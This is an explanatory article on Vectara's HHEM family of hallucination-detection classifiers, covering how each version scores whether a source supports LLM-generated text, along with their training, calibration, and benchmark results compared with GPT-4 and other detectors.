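# Vectara's Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model (HHEM) and its versions

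## What HHEM measures and how the first version was built

The Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model (HHEM) is a family of small machine-learning classifiers from Vectara, a company that sells search and question-answering software. An HHEM model takes a source text and a text that a large language model (LLM) generated from it, and returns a score from 0 to 1 for how well the source supports the generated text. Vectara released the first version openly in November 2023. Developers use it and its successors to check LLM output.

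### Premise, hypothesis and support

The source text is the *premise*, and the text being judged is the *hypothesis*. Vectara's page for HHEM-2.1-Open, its open model from 2024, defines a hypothesis as hallucinated when the premise does not support it. A text is factually consistent with its source when the source supports everything in it. Many people use "hallucination" more loosely, for any falsehood a chatbot produces. Vectara warned readers in a note at the start of its *HHEM v2* that it used the word to refer to factual consistency.

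Under this definition, a hypothesis is hallucinated if the premise doesn't support it, even if the hypothesis is true. Vectara's standard example pairs the premise "The capital of France is Berlin" with the hypothesis "The capital of France is Paris". The hypothesis is true but hallucinated, and HHEM-2.1-Open gives the pair a score of 0.011. This kind of error is common. An LLM learns many facts in training and may answer from those instead of from the document in its prompt. For example, if the document is a company's new price list but the LLM was trained on the old one, it may give a customer the wrong price.

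One text can also support another without the reverse being true. "I am in California" supports "I am in United States", and Vectara reports a score of 0.65 for that pair. When the sentences are swapped, the score drops to 0.13, since a person in the United States could be in any state. A user who gives HHEM the texts in the wrong order therefore gets a score for support in the opposite direction.

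The premise in the California pair never mentions the United States, so the classifier has to use knowledge of geography to find the support. In the Paris example, it has to ignore such knowledge. People do this easily, but the definition does not distinguish knowledge that helps interpret a premise from knowledge that replaces it, a problem Vectara does not discuss. This may be why the California pair scores only 0.65, even though no reader would doubt the inference.

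### Retrieval-augmented generation

Vectara's interest in the problem came from its product, which answers customers' questions about documents they upload. It uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG): it searches the documents for relevant passages, puts them in an LLM's prompt, and has the LLM write an answer from them. In *Cut the Bull... Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, the Vectara post that launched HHEM, the researcher Simon Hughes compared this to moving from closed-book to open-book question answering, because the LLM draws on retrieved text instead of its own knowledge. He noted that Bing Chat and Google's chat features for web search worked the same way.

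RAG reduces hallucination but does not end it. Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), a team from Vectara and several universities, found that LLMs using RAG still frequently add unsupported information or contradict the context they receive. A company selling RAG therefore needs a way to check whether the LLM kept to the passages. Vectara's companion launch post, *Measuring Hallucinations in RAG Systems*, focused on this problem. Vectara had a direct stake in it because, at the time, OpenAI's models wrote the answers for its customers, GPT-3.5 on one plan and GPT-4 on another, and anything those models made up reached customers as Vectara's answer.

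Hughes used summarization as the test case because the LLM in a RAG system condenses search results. How accurately it summarizes should therefore indicate how accurately it answers from retrieved text. This is a reasonable approximation, though answering a question also involves choosing among passages, which summarizing a single article does not.

In one of his examples, a short news item reported that police had found plants in a warehouse, in "an elaborate grow house", and had arrested a man. PaLM, a Google model of the time, summarized it as a find of cannabis plants worth an estimated £100,000, though the source named neither the plant nor a value. In another example, the source described the actor Mark Wahlberg as a fan of the boxer Manny Pacquiao, but an LLM wrote that Pacquiao was a fan of Wahlberg.

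Hughes did not strictly follow the definition that Vectara later wrote down. PaLM's chat version expanded a one-sentence biography of the Indian film director Veeru Devgan into a paragraph about his family and films. To show that the additions included hallucinations, Hughes searched Google and found that one of the films was not directed by Devgan. The search was unnecessary under the later definition, because every added detail counts as hallucinated even if it is true. HHEM, whose only input is the two texts, could not have made this check.

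### Simon Hughes and the name

Hughes was an AI researcher and machine-learning engineer at Vectara. Before that, he was known mainly among search engineers for his work on vector search, which finds documents by comparing numerical representations of their meaning instead of matching words. Hacker News user binarymax (2023) recalled in *Tell HN* that Hughes was showing how to add vector search to the search engine Solr as early as 2016.

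The model did not carry Hughes's name at first. In its press release of 6 November 2023, Vectara (2023) called it the Hallucination Evaluation Model, which its companion post shortened to HEM. Vectara's forum announcement, *Measuring Hallucinations in LLMs*, calls it only "an open source model". Hughes's own launch post, which Vectara's blog index also dates to 6 November, now has "Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model (HHEM)" in its subtitle, but the body still uses "our hallucination evaluation model". Vectara evidently changed the subtitle later.

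Dates from several sources show that Vectara renamed the model in the second half of November 2023, after Hughes's death and some weeks after the launch. The edit history of *hallucination_evaluation_model*, the model's page on the sharing platform Hugging Face, shows that Hughes uploaded the first files on 25 October and made his last edit on 16 November. On 29 November a colleague, Ofer Mendelevitch, added a picture of a candle and a line in memory of "Simon Mark Hughes". Vectara later wrote on the Hugging Face blog (2024) that Hughes had died suddenly of natural causes that November and that it had named the model in his honour. The Hacker News notice reported the renaming, and an aggregator's summary of the notice, Best of AI's *Tell HN* (2023), is dated 30 November.

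### How HHEM-1.0-Open works

Vectara now calls this first model HHEM-1.0-Open, or HHEM-1.0. Hughes drew on research, begun before ChatGPT, into detecting summaries that misstate their source. Researchers in that field had assembled two large test collections, SummaC and TRUE, of generated texts with human labels for consistency. In the launch post, Hughes reported results close to or better than those of the leading published detectors.

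Much of this work is based on natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither ("neutral"). *NLI to the Rescue* (Badathala, Saxena and Bhattacharyya, 2023) applied these classes to summaries, treating contradictions and neutral statements as two kinds of hallucination and entailed statements as free of it. HHEM merges the two kinds, so a user cannot tell from the score which one the classifier has found. For example, "Berlin" against "Paris" is a contradiction and the £100,000 of cannabis is a neutral addition, but both should score near 0.

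Vectara built HHEM-1.0-Open from DeBERTa-v3-base, a Microsoft language model that analyses text rather than generating it. HHEM-1.0-Open has 184 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), while the smallest LLMs that Hughes tested with it had about 7 billion. The weights file in Vectara's *hallucination_evaluation_model* repository is 738 megabytes, small enough for the classifier to run on an ordinary computer.

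Training had two stages, which Hughes outlined in the original model card, Vectara's *Cross-Encoder for Hallucination Detection*. The model first learned NLI. The card lists two datasets for that task: SNLI, whose premises are captions of photographs, and MultiNLI, which covers more kinds of writing. Further training, or fine-tuning, then used data with labels for factual consistency:

- FEVER pairs claims with evidence from Wikipedia.
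- VitaminC does the same with evidence from successive revisions of Wikipedia pages, where a small edit can reverse the verdict.
- PAWS consists of sentence pairs that share most of their words but may differ in meaning, much as "Wahlberg was a fan of Manny" differs from its reverse.

These three datasets hold single sentences and short claims. None contains summaries of full articles, although the card describes all three as summarization datasets. Vectara therefore trained HHEM-1.0-Open largely on texts much shorter than the news stories and retrieved passages it was meant for.

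For the second stage, the training script on the card loads a copy of DeBERTa-v3-base already trained for NLI and replaces its three outputs, one per class, with a single output. Each training example is a source, a summary and a label, 1 for consistent and 0 for hallucinated, and the script goes through the whole set five times. Hughes did not state how many examples came from each dataset, so others can follow the procedure but cannot reproduce the model exactly.

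HHEM-1.0-Open is a *cross-encoder*, which processes the premise and the hypothesis together as one sequence with a separator between them. Each word of the hypothesis can then affect how the model represents each word of the premise, and vice versa. Vector search usually converts each text into a list of numbers separately, then compares the lists. This is much faster over millions of documents, but the usual comparison gives the same result in both directions and tends to rate two sentences as close when they share a topic and most of their words. Both properties are problems for a detector that has to distinguish California from the United States, or a fan from an idol.

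The single output is a number *x* that can take any value. The formula 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1. An *x* of 0 gives a score of 0.5, and Vectara treats anything below 0.5 as a likely hallucination. The model card includes some sample scores, given here with the sentences shortened:

| Premise | Hypothesis | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A rider on a horse jumps over a broken-down airplane | Someone is outdoors on a horse | 0.996 |
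| A man buys a drink in a bar | A bloke swigs alcohol at a pub | 0.61 |
| A rider on a horse jumps over a broken-down airplane | Someone orders an omelette at a diner | 0.0005 |
| A boy jumps on a skateboard on a red bridge | The boy skates on a blue bridge | 0.0002 |

The horse sentences come from SNLI, which was part of HHEM-1.0-Open's training data, so the model's confidence about them is weak evidence of its accuracy on new text. In the bar example, the man buys a drink but may not have drunk it, and the drink may not be alcoholic. On a strict reading the premise does not support the hypothesis, but the score counts as consistent and Vectara presents the pair as a positive example. The model card calls the score a probability but gives no evidence that 61% of pairs scoring 0.61 are consistent.

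HHEM-1.0-Open's tightest restriction is length. The source and summary together must fit within 512 tokens, the words and word fragments into which a language model divides text. In English that is a little under 400 words. An 80-word summary takes roughly 110 tokens and leaves room for about 300 words of source, so two-thirds of a 900-word news article does not fit. Software of this kind commonly cuts the excess from the end of the longer text, which means the classifier never receives the final paragraphs. A summary that correctly reports something from them then looks unsupported, and one that contradicts them can pass. The problem is worse in RAG, where a system often retrieves several passages for one question. Vectara gave this as the reason for lifting the limit in its later open model.

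Descriptions of HHEM often mix up its versions. For example, the entry in the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* describes a DeBERTa-based model that supports several languages. The first model, HHEM-1.0-Open, is based on DeBERTa but is for English, and only later commercial versions support several languages.

### How to measure a detector

Suppose people have found hallucinations in 20 of 100 summaries. A detector checks all 100 and flags 15, including 12 of those 20.

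| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Consistent | 3 | 77 | 80 |

*Recall* is the share of hallucinated summaries that the detector flags, here 12 of 20, or 60%. *Precision* is the share of flagged summaries that are hallucinated, here 12 of 15, or 80%. A detector that flags only blatant cases has high precision and low recall, and one that flags nearly everything has the reverse. *F1* combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is 69% here. F1 is low if either precision or recall is low.

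Plain accuracy, the share of all 100 summaries that the detector classifies correctly, is 89%, only 9 points higher than a detector that never flags anything would score. *Balanced accuracy* removes this advantage of never flagging by averaging the accuracy on hallucinated summaries and the accuracy on consistent ones. The detector correctly classifies 60% of the hallucinated summaries and 77 of the 80 consistent ones, or 96%, so its balanced accuracy is 78%. A detector that never flags anything gets 0% and 100%, an average of 50%. Flagging everything also gives 50%, as does coin-flipping on average.

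All of these figures depend on the threshold. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.7 makes the classifier flag more texts, so recall rises or stays the same, but precision usually falls. Researchers therefore sometimes report the *AUC*, the area under a curve that covers every threshold. For HHEM, it equals the chance that a randomly chosen consistent text scores higher than a randomly chosen hallucinated one.

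## The second generation and the split between open and commercial models

HHEM-1.0-Open was the only version of HHEM until spring 2024, when Vectara built a successor and kept it for its own platform. Vectara has since released one more open model and three more commercial ones. "Undisclosed" in the table marks details that Vectara has not published.

| Version | Date | Access | Base model | Parameters | Input length | Languages |
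|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HHEM-1.0-Open | November 2023 | Open, Apache 2.0 licence | DeBERTa-v3-base | 184 million | 512 tokens | English |
| HHEM-2.0 | April 2024 | Commercial | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | No fixed limit | English, French, German |
| HHEM-2.1 | August 2024 | Commercial | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | About 8,000 tokens | English, French, German |
| HHEM-2.1-Open | August 2024 | Open, Apache 2.0 licence | FLAN-T5-base | 110 million | No fixed limit | English |
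| HHEM-2.2 | January 2025 | Commercial | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | About 16,000 tokens | 8 |
| HHEM-2.3 | June 2025 | Commercial | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | No fixed limit | 11 |

Vectara announced HHEM-2.0 on its forum on 16 April 2024 and HHEM-2.1 on 5 August. It released HHEM-2.1-Open alongside HHEM-2.1, about a month later than it had estimated when a forum user asked for an open version. HHEM-2.2 added Portuguese, Spanish, Arabic, Chinese and Korean, and HHEM-2.3 added Russian, Japanese and Hindi. Vectara's release notes, which run to November 2026, list no version newer than HHEM-2.3.

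Vectara's stated input lengths are hard to reconcile. The company advertised HHEM-2.0 as having an unlimited context window, hardware permitting, but *HHEM*, its post announcing HHEM-2.2, reports an increase from 8k to 16k tokens. The 8k and 16k figures are probably limits that Vectara set on its platform to keep response times down.

### The Factual Consistency Score and calibration

HHEM appears on Vectara's platform as the *Factual Consistency Score*, a number from 0 to 1 that comes with each generated answer. Vectara launched the score in March 2024, three weeks before describing the model behind it, HHEM-2.0. The launch post, *Automating Hallucination Detection*, suggested an adjustable starting cutoff of 0.5 and proposed that customers show the score to their own users as a sign of answer quality.

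Until then, developers had mostly used an *LLM as a judge*, prompting a model such as GPT-4 to decide whether the source supports a text. Vectara said such a judge took a few seconds, while HHEM-2.0 took less than 50 milliseconds in most cases.

Vectara also claimed that the new score was *calibrated*, meaning that users can read it as a probability. If HHEM-2.0 gives 100 answers a score of 0.8, about 80 of them should be consistent with their sources. A classifier's raw scores may not match the true probabilities, because training on labels of 0 and 1 pushes scores towards those extremes. For example, a classifier may give 0.99 to a group of texts of which only 85% are consistent. Calibration uses labelled examples to correct this, so that a raw 0.99 becomes 0.85 in this example.

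The probability applies to the answer as a whole, so a score of 0.8 does not mean that the source supports 80% of the sentences. *Hallucination evaluation*, a page of Vectara's current documentation, explains a score of 0.40 as a 40% chance that the summary is free of hallucinations, "however minor". A long answer with one wrong date could therefore score as low as one that an LLM made up entirely.

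The vast majority of HHEM-2.0's raw scores were close to 0 or 1, which Vectara took as overconfidence and a possible sign of overfitting (matching the training examples too closely). Calibration spread the scores out and moved the peak at the lower end from the lowest interval to between 0.1 and 0.2. If the calibration is right, between 10% and 20% of the texts with the lowest raw scores were consistent.

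Vectara calibrated HHEM-2.0 on two human-labeled datasets, the test portion of AggreFact (summaries collected from earlier research) and the summaries in RAGTruth (written by LLMs such as GPT-4 and Llama 2). It used parts of the same datasets to report the model's accuracy, so that test was not fully independent. Vectara did not report whether the model's probabilities were accurate on other data.

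Calibrated scores may not be accurate probabilities where hallucinations are rarer or more common than in the calibration data. Suppose half of the calibration texts were consistent. Among those scoring 0.8, consistent texts outnumber hallucinated ones by 4 to 1. If a customer's LLM gives consistent answers nine times out of ten, the ratio at that score is nine times as high, or 36 to 1, assuming the two kinds of text are as hard to tell apart as before. An answer scoring 0.8 then has a 97% chance of being consistent, rather than 80%. Customers who want to use the score as a probability should check it against labelled answers of their own.

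### HHEM-2.1 and the "Boyhood" summary

Vectara's *HHEM 2.1*, the announcement of the August 2024 models, uses a summary of the film *Boyhood* to show how much HHEM had improved since the first version. The source is a short paragraph about a boy growing up in Texas with divorced parents. The summary starts by naming Richard Linklater as the director, and Linklater and Vanessa Taylor as the writers, then repeats much of the source almost word for word. The source doesn't name a director or writer.

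HHEM-1.0-Open scored the summary 0.9788, close to full support, while HHEM-2.1 scored it 0.2576, well below the usual cutoff of 0.5. The summary added that Linklater directed the film, which is true, and a writing credit that is partly false because he wrote it alone. Both additions are hallucinations under Vectara's definition.

The first model may have made its mistake because the rest of the summary closely matches the source. HHEM gives one score for a whole text, so a long supported passage may have outweighed a short unsupported one. The model's 512-token limit cannot explain the mistake, because the two texts together are far shorter than that.

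In this example, Vectara compared the old open model with the new commercial one and gave no score for HHEM-2.1-Open, so the example is less informative about that model. It is also a single example that Vectara chose, which makes it weak evidence of how often HHEM-2.1 catches such additions.

### How HHEM-2.1-Open works

HHEM-2.1-Open is based on Google's language model FLAN-T5-base. T5 models have an encoder, which processes the input text, and a decoder, which generates text. The FLAN versions were trained further on many tasks phrased as instructions, including natural language inference. Vectara kept only the encoder, which has about 110 million of FLAN-T5-base's roughly 250 million parameters, and added a small output layer. The weights file in Vectara's repository is 439 megabytes, which matches that count at four bytes per parameter.

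The model computes a score in four steps:

1. The software inserts the two texts into a fixed template. The template starts with a padding token, which normally just fills empty space, and the instruction "Determine if the hypothesis is true given the premise?" The premise and the hypothesis follow, each with a label.
2. The encoder processes the whole sequence together, as in HHEM-1.0-Open.
3. The output layer produces two numbers at every position, one for "hallucinated" and one for "consistent". HHEM keeps the two numbers from the first position, that of the padding token, and ignores the rest.
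4. A function called *softmax* turns those two numbers into the score.

If *h* is the output for "hallucinated" and *c* the output for "consistent", the formula is:

score = e^c / (e^h + e^c) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(c − h)))

Only the difference between the outputs matters, since adding the same amount to both leaves the score unchanged. The second form is the formula from HHEM-1.0-Open, with *c − h* in place of its single output *x*. Anyone who has a score can work backwards to the difference:

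c − h = ln(score / (1 − score))

For example, "I am in California" supports "I am in United States" with a score of 0.6474. Dividing 0.6474 by 0.3526 gives 1.836, whose natural logarithm is 0.61. The table repeats this calculation for all seven pairs on Vectara's model card, with some sentences shortened.

| Premise | Hypothesis | Score | c − h |
|---|---|---|---|
| The capital of France is Berlin | The capital of France is Paris | 0.0111 | −4.49 |
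| I am in California | I am in United States | 0.6474 | 0.61 |
| I am in United States | I am in California | 0.1290 | −1.91 |
| Mark Wahlberg was a fan of Manny | Manny was a fan of Mark Wahlberg | 0.0543 | −2.86 |
| A rider on a horse jumps over a broken-down airplane | Someone is outdoors on a horse | 0.8969 | 2.16 |
| A boy jumps on a skateboard on a red bridge | The boy skates down the sidewalk on a red bridge | 0.1846 | −1.49 |
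| A blond man drinks from a public water fountain | A blond man is reading a book | 0.0050 | −5.29 |

The two Wahlberg sentences contain the same words, so the low score must come from the difference in word order. A cutoff of 0.7 would flag the California pair as a hallucination.

The score is also a poor guide to how serious an error is. The fountain pair scores lower than the pair about the capital of France, even though the man at the fountain could conceivably be reading too, while Paris and Berlin cannot both be the capital.

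Because the weights are public, other people have examined and converted the model. The Hugging Face user tcapelle complained about Vectara's packaging in *not loading from checkpoint* and pointed out that the underlying model was "just a flan-t5-base for token classification". Token classification normally means labelling each word of a text, for instance to mark names, so the output layer produces numbers at every position. Familiar Tools' *HHEM-2.1-Open (ONNX)* is a version of the model converted to a format that runs without Python or Vectara's custom code. Its scores stayed within 0.001 of the original's.

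Vectara's prediction function adds the template automatically. Users of some other tools must add it themselves. If they forget, the model still returns a score, but for a kind of input that Vectara did not train it on.

HHEM-2.1-Open needs less than 600 megabytes of memory at its normal precision. Vectara found that the model took just under 1.5 seconds to process a premise and hypothesis totaling 2,000 tokens on an Intel Xeon w7-3445, a workstation processor. It reported that the model can also run on consumer graphics cards.

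Vectara does not claim that the open model is calibrated. Its model card defines only the ends of the scale, where 0 means the hypothesis has no support and 1 means it has full support. The scores for "hallucinated" and "consistent" look like probabilities because the softmax makes them add up to 1, but it would do the same in an untrained model. Users can rank texts by the score, but they should choose a cutoff by testing several on labelled examples from their own application.

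For the same reason, scores from the open and commercial models are not interchangeable. Vectara's *Evaluate factual consistency*, the current documentation for its scoring service, shows a score of 0.23 for a sample text that places the Eiffel Tower in Berlin when the sources place it in Paris. If that is real output and not a placeholder, the commercial model scores a plain contradiction far higher than the open model does in its own Berlin example, which scores 0.0111.

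### Unlimited input and long documents

HHEM-2.1-Open has no fixed input limit and can process any text that fits in memory. Its base model, T5, represents word order by the distance between tokens and treats all distances beyond 128 tokens as the same. Many other language models number each position up to a fixed maximum and cannot process text beyond it.

That does not guarantee a good judgement. To score a summary of a long report, the model has to find the few sentences that matter among thousands of words, and it may have had little training in this. Google trained T5 mainly on sequences of up to 512 tokens. When an input exceeds the base model's stated maximum, the software prints a warning, which Vectara tells users to ignore. The program keeps running, but the input is then longer than most of what T5 was trained on.

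Vectara itself later acknowledged the problem in *Hallucination Detection*, a comparison of HHEM-2.1-Open with HHEM-2.3. The company distinguished the length of text a model accepts from its "effective context window". In its tests, the open model missed more hallucinations on long sources in some datasets, but fewer in another.

Long inputs are also slow because this kind of encoder compares every token with every other, so doubling the length quadruples the comparisons. Vectara reported that HHEM-2.2 took less than half a second at 4,096 tokens, less than 1.5 seconds at 8,192 and about 5 seconds at 16,384.

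### What users of each version get

Anyone can download HHEM-2.1-Open, modify it and use it in a product, including a commercial one. It runs on the user's own computer, so confidential documents can stay there. But Vectara has published less about this model's training than Hughes did about the first model's. Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, wrote that the details "remain confidential", except that the data included RAGTruth's training set. RAGTruth's test set is therefore an easier test for this model than material from an unrelated source.

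HHEM-2.3 is available only through Vectara's platform. Since April 2025, customers have also been able to submit text generated outside Vectara's own RAG system, along with its sources, and get a score. The service supports 11 languages, while the open model supports only English. Vectara's *Evaluate Factual Consistency API Definition* describes an earlier version of the service that returned an error if the customer specified an unsupported language. The current version returns a normal-looking score for text in any language, but Vectara warns that scores for unsupported languages, such as Italian, are unreliable.

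Vectara recommends HHEM-2.3 for "mission-critical enterprise applications" because it handles long sources better, supports more languages and did better in the company's own tests. Vectara has not explained why it keeps the model's weights private. The reason is presumably commercial, since Vectara sells the platform and its post recommending the model ends by offering a free trial.

An outsider with an account can test HHEM-2.3 on labelled texts and measure its accuracy and calibration, but cannot find out why it does well or badly. Vectara describes the base model only as "more advanced" than T5 and has not disclosed its size or training data, so no one outside the company can rule out that the training data overlapped with the benchmarks on which Vectara reports its results.

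Outsiders also cannot control which version of the commercial model they use. Vectara has retired HHEM-2.2, and since August 2026 requests for it have returned scores from HHEM-2.3. This keeps old software working, but researchers can no longer reproduce results from HHEM-2.2. Vectara made a similar complaint about LLM judges in 2024, when its results for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 differed sharply from published ones and it suspected OpenAI's updates were the cause. Users of HHEM-2.1-Open can avoid unwanted version changes by keeping a copy of the weights.

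## How well HHEM detects unsupported text

HHEM's usual weakness is recall. Most of the summaries it flags contain hallucinations, but it also misses many hallucinated summaries. In Vectara's own tests, the newest commercial version misses far fewer than the open one, but outside researchers have measured lower recall for the commercial service than Vectara did.

### Vectara's tests of HHEM-1.0-Open and HHEM-2.0

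At the launch in 2023, Vectara compared HHEM-1.0-Open with two SummaC models, AlignScore and TrueTeacher, the detectors with the best published results at the time. Google's TrueTeacher has 11 billion parameters, about 60 times as many as HHEM-1.0-Open. In Vectara's averages of five results per detector, HHEM-1.0-Open scored 0.837, TrueTeacher 0.828, AlignScore 0.815 and the better SummaC model just under 0.78.

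HHEM had the best results on the SummaC collection, but on the five summary datasets in TRUE its AUC was 0.850, behind TrueTeacher (0.868) and AlignScore (0.854). Vectara left FEVER and VitaminC out of the TRUE results because it had trained HHEM on them, but it kept PAWS, another TRUE dataset in HHEM's training data. HHEM's balanced accuracy on SummaC was 76.4%, but Vectara tuned a separate threshold for each dataset and each detector. This is fair to the competitors, but a user who applies a single threshold of 0.5 to every dataset should expect lower accuracy.

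Vectara tested HHEM-2.0 on summaries from *RAGTruth* (2024), a corpus of nearly 18,000 LLM responses in which annotators marked hallucinations word by word. It reported a precision of 81.48% and a recall of 10.78%. These percentages, together with those on the later model card, fit a test set of 900 summaries, 204 of them hallucinated. That would mean HHEM-2.0 flagged 27 summaries, 22 of them correctly, and passed the other 873. Of those it passed, 21% were hallucinated, compared with 23% of the whole set, so a pass was almost no evidence that a summary was free of hallucinations.

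Vectara had calibrated HHEM-2.0 on some of the same data. Calibration normally rescales scores without changing their order, so it should not affect how well the model ranks texts. But it does change which texts fall below 0.5, so precision and recall may be worse on new data. Calibration may also help explain the low recall, because when more than three-quarters of the summaries are consistent, a well-calibrated probability drops below 50% only on strong evidence of a hallucination. A higher cutoff would probably have caught more hallucinations.

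### HHEM-2.1-Open against its predecessor and GPT-4

The model card for HHEM-2.1-Open compares it with HHEM-1.0-Open and two OpenAI models that Vectara prompted as judges, GPT-3.5 Turbo from January 2024 and GPT-4 from June 2023. One of the three test sets is AggreFact-SOTA, the part of AggreFact with summaries from T5, BART and Pegasus, models that predate ChatGPT.

| Test set | Detector | Balanced accuracy | Recall | Precision |
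|---|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-SOTA | HHEM-1.0-Open | 78.87% | 70.81% | 67.27% |
| | HHEM-2.1-Open | 76.55% | 68.48% | 65.13% |
| | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 72.19% | 58.48% | 63.49% |
| | GPT-4 | 73.78% | 53.03% | 80.28% |
| RAGTruth summaries | HHEM-1.0-Open | 53.36% | 9.31% | 51.35% |
| | HHEM-2.1-Open | 64.42% | 31.86% | 75.58% |
| | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 58.49% | 18.14% | 82.22% |
| | GPT-4 | 62.62% | 26.96% | 82.09% |
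| RAGTruth questions | HHEM-1.0-Open | 52.58% | 16.25% | 24.07% |
| | HHEM-2.1-Open | 74.28% | 54.38% | 66.92% |
| | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 56.16% | 18.13% | 40.28% |
| | GPT-4 | 74.11% | 56.88% | 58.71% |

HHEM-2.1-Open caught 65 of the 204 hallucinated summaries in RAGTruth, up from its predecessor's 19, with only three more false alarms. On AggreFact-SOTA, it did slightly worse than its predecessor. One possible reason for the difference, which Vectara pointed out, is that AggreFact-SOTA covers older language models. Another is that Vectara trained HHEM-2.1-Open on RAGTruth's training set, so some of its gain there may come from familiarity with that corpus.

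The card also gives the wrong F1 for HHEM-1.0-Open on AggreFact-SOTA. It lists 90.47%, but the precision and recall beside it give 69.0%. An earlier revision of Vectara's card has the same error. The 90.47% is almost certainly the F1 for detecting *consistent* summaries, because Tamber and colleagues report an average of 79.7% over the two classes, which matches the average of 69.0% and 90.47%. With the correct figure, HHEM-1.0-Open leads HHEM-2.1-Open (66.77%) by about 2 points rather than 24.

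Vectara concluded from the card's results that HHEM-2.1-Open outperforms GPT-4 on all three test sets. On RAGTruth's questions, its lead is 0.17 points of balanced accuracy. Judging by the reported percentages, GPT-4 caught 91 of the 160 hallucinated answers and raised 64 false alarms, while HHEM caught 87 and raised 43. GPT-4 would have scored higher if it had caught one more. The two were effectively tied on these questions, which is still a good result for a model that runs on an ordinary processor.

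HHEM-2.1-Open's lead over GPT-4 on summaries is also uncertain, because other researchers measured GPT-4 very differently. Vectara found that GPT-4 had a precision of 82.09% and a recall of 26.96%, while the RAGTruth paper had reported 46.9% and 82.2%. Vectara's figures give GPT-4 an F1 of 40.59%, below HHEM-2.1-Open's 44.83%, but RAGTruth's give it about 60%. Vectara suspected that OpenAI's updates caused the difference but did not test this. Differences in the prompt or the exact GPT-4 version could also explain it.

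The commercial HHEM-2.1 had a higher F1 score than either GPT model in all three of Vectara's tests. The only method it did not beat was RAGAS running on GPT-4. RAGAS splits a text into claims and has an LLM check each one. It could take 35 seconds to judge a text with 4,096 tokens of context, while HHEM-2.1 took 0.6 seconds on a consumer graphics card.

### HHEM-2.3 and long sources

In September 2025, Vectara compared HHEM-2.3 with HHEM-2.1-Open on RAGTruth's questions and summaries and on the MediaSum (broadcast interviews) and MeetingBank (council meetings) parts of TofuEval, a benchmark of LLM summaries of dialogue. Vectara counted text scoring 0.5 or less as hallucinated, and split each dataset by source length to see how it affected the results.

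On RAGTruth's summaries, HHEM-2.3 had a recall of at least 0.758 at every length, while the open model's recall never exceeded 0.377. HHEM-2.3 gave hallucinated summaries a median score of at most 0.063. The open model's median was at least 0.643, which means it rated the typical hallucinated summary as consistent. HHEM-2.3 also had higher precision, so its higher recall did not come simply from flagging more texts.

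HHEM-2.3's recall of 0.758 on RAGTruth may be higher than it would be on new text, because Vectara may have tested the model on texts it was trained on. Vectara chose the splits so that each group had at least 1,000 samples, but RAGTruth's test set contains only about 900 summaries. The company therefore seems to have included texts from the training set, which it had used to train the open model. It has not disclosed whether it also trained HHEM-2.3 on those texts.

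TofuEval contains subtler errors, such as opinions that a summary presents as facts. The table gives balanced accuracy for sources shorter and longer than 4,608 characters, roughly 750 words.

| Dataset | Model | Shorter sources | Longer sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| MediaSum | HHEM-2.1-Open | 71.57% | 62.58% |
| | HHEM-2.3 | 78.48% | 78.20% |
| MeetingBank | HHEM-2.1-Open | 63.44% | 78.60% |
| | HHEM-2.3 | 77.92% | 86.00% |

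The interview results are consistent with Vectara's explanation that the open model struggles with long sources. The open model's recall fell from 0.526 on shorter interviews to 0.328 on longer ones, while HHEM-2.3's balanced accuracy held steady. On the council meetings, however, both models did better with longer sources. The open model's recall nearly doubled, from 0.345 to 0.668, and its median score for hallucinated summaries dropped from 0.82 to 0.082. Vectara called that drop surprising and did not explain it. Longer meetings may differ from shorter ones in other ways, such as the kinds of mistakes LLMs make when summarizing them. To isolate the effect of length, Vectara could have added irrelevant text to the same sources and scored the same summaries again.

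HHEM-2.3 beat the open model in every one of these groups. Vectara did not include any LLM judges in the comparison.

### Hard cases: FaithBench and FaithJudge

Researchers from Vectara and several universities, some of whom had also developed HHEM, built a deliberately difficult test called *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2025). They started from summaries by ten LLMs and looked for source passages on which five popular detectors, including HHEM-2.1-Open, often disagreed. Eleven annotators then labelled 750 summaries of 75 passages.

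HHEM-2.1-Open had a balanced accuracy of 51.98%, barely above chance, and the commercial HHEM-2.1 had 55.27%. GPT-4o with a simple prompt reached 56.18%, and the reasoning model o1-mini reached 61.17%. RAGAS with GPT-4o had the highest balanced accuracy, at 62.31%. For most detectors, more than half of the errors were clear hallucinations that they accepted as consistent.

These results do not indicate how often HHEM is wrong in ordinary use. The researchers left out the easy cases, and choosing texts on which HHEM-2.1-Open disagreed with other detectors overrepresents its mistakes. They also counted "benign" hallucinations, which are true or sensible but not supported by the source, as consistent. Vectara defines these as hallucinations, so HHEM was marked wrong for some flags that were correct under Vectara's definition.

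Tamber and colleagues avoided the second problem by leaving out benign and questionable cases. They tested a wider range of detectors on four datasets. The table below shows some of their results for whole summaries, in balanced accuracy. The LLM judges in the table used the same prompt.

| Detector | Parameters | AggreFact-SOTA | RAGTruth summaries | MeetingBank | FaithBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
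| HHEM-1.0-Open | 184 million | 78.9% | 53.4% | 56.5% | 50.5% | 59.8% |
| HHEM-2.1-Open | 110 million | 76.6% | 64.4% | 69.4% | 52.6% | 65.8% |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck | 7 billion | 79.9% | 79.4% | 78.8% | 55.7% | 73.5% |
| Qwen-2.5 | 7 billion | 72.8% | 67.6% | 69.0% | 53.4% | 65.7% |
| GPT-4o | Undisclosed | 80.4% | 85.1% | 81.6% | 62.5% | 77.4% |
| o3-mini (high effort) | Undisclosed | 82.6% | 83.2% | 75.6% | 63.3% | 76.2% |

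HHEM-2.1-Open scored 13 points higher than its predecessor on MeetingBank, so familiarity with RAGTruth cannot explain all of its improvement. It also matched Qwen-2.5, an LLM with over 60 times as many parameters. But GPT-4o scored higher than HHEM-2.1-Open on every dataset, by almost 21 points on RAGTruth's summaries. Vectara's claim that its small model outperforms GPT-4 was therefore true, at best, only for the older GPT-4 that the company tested in 2024.

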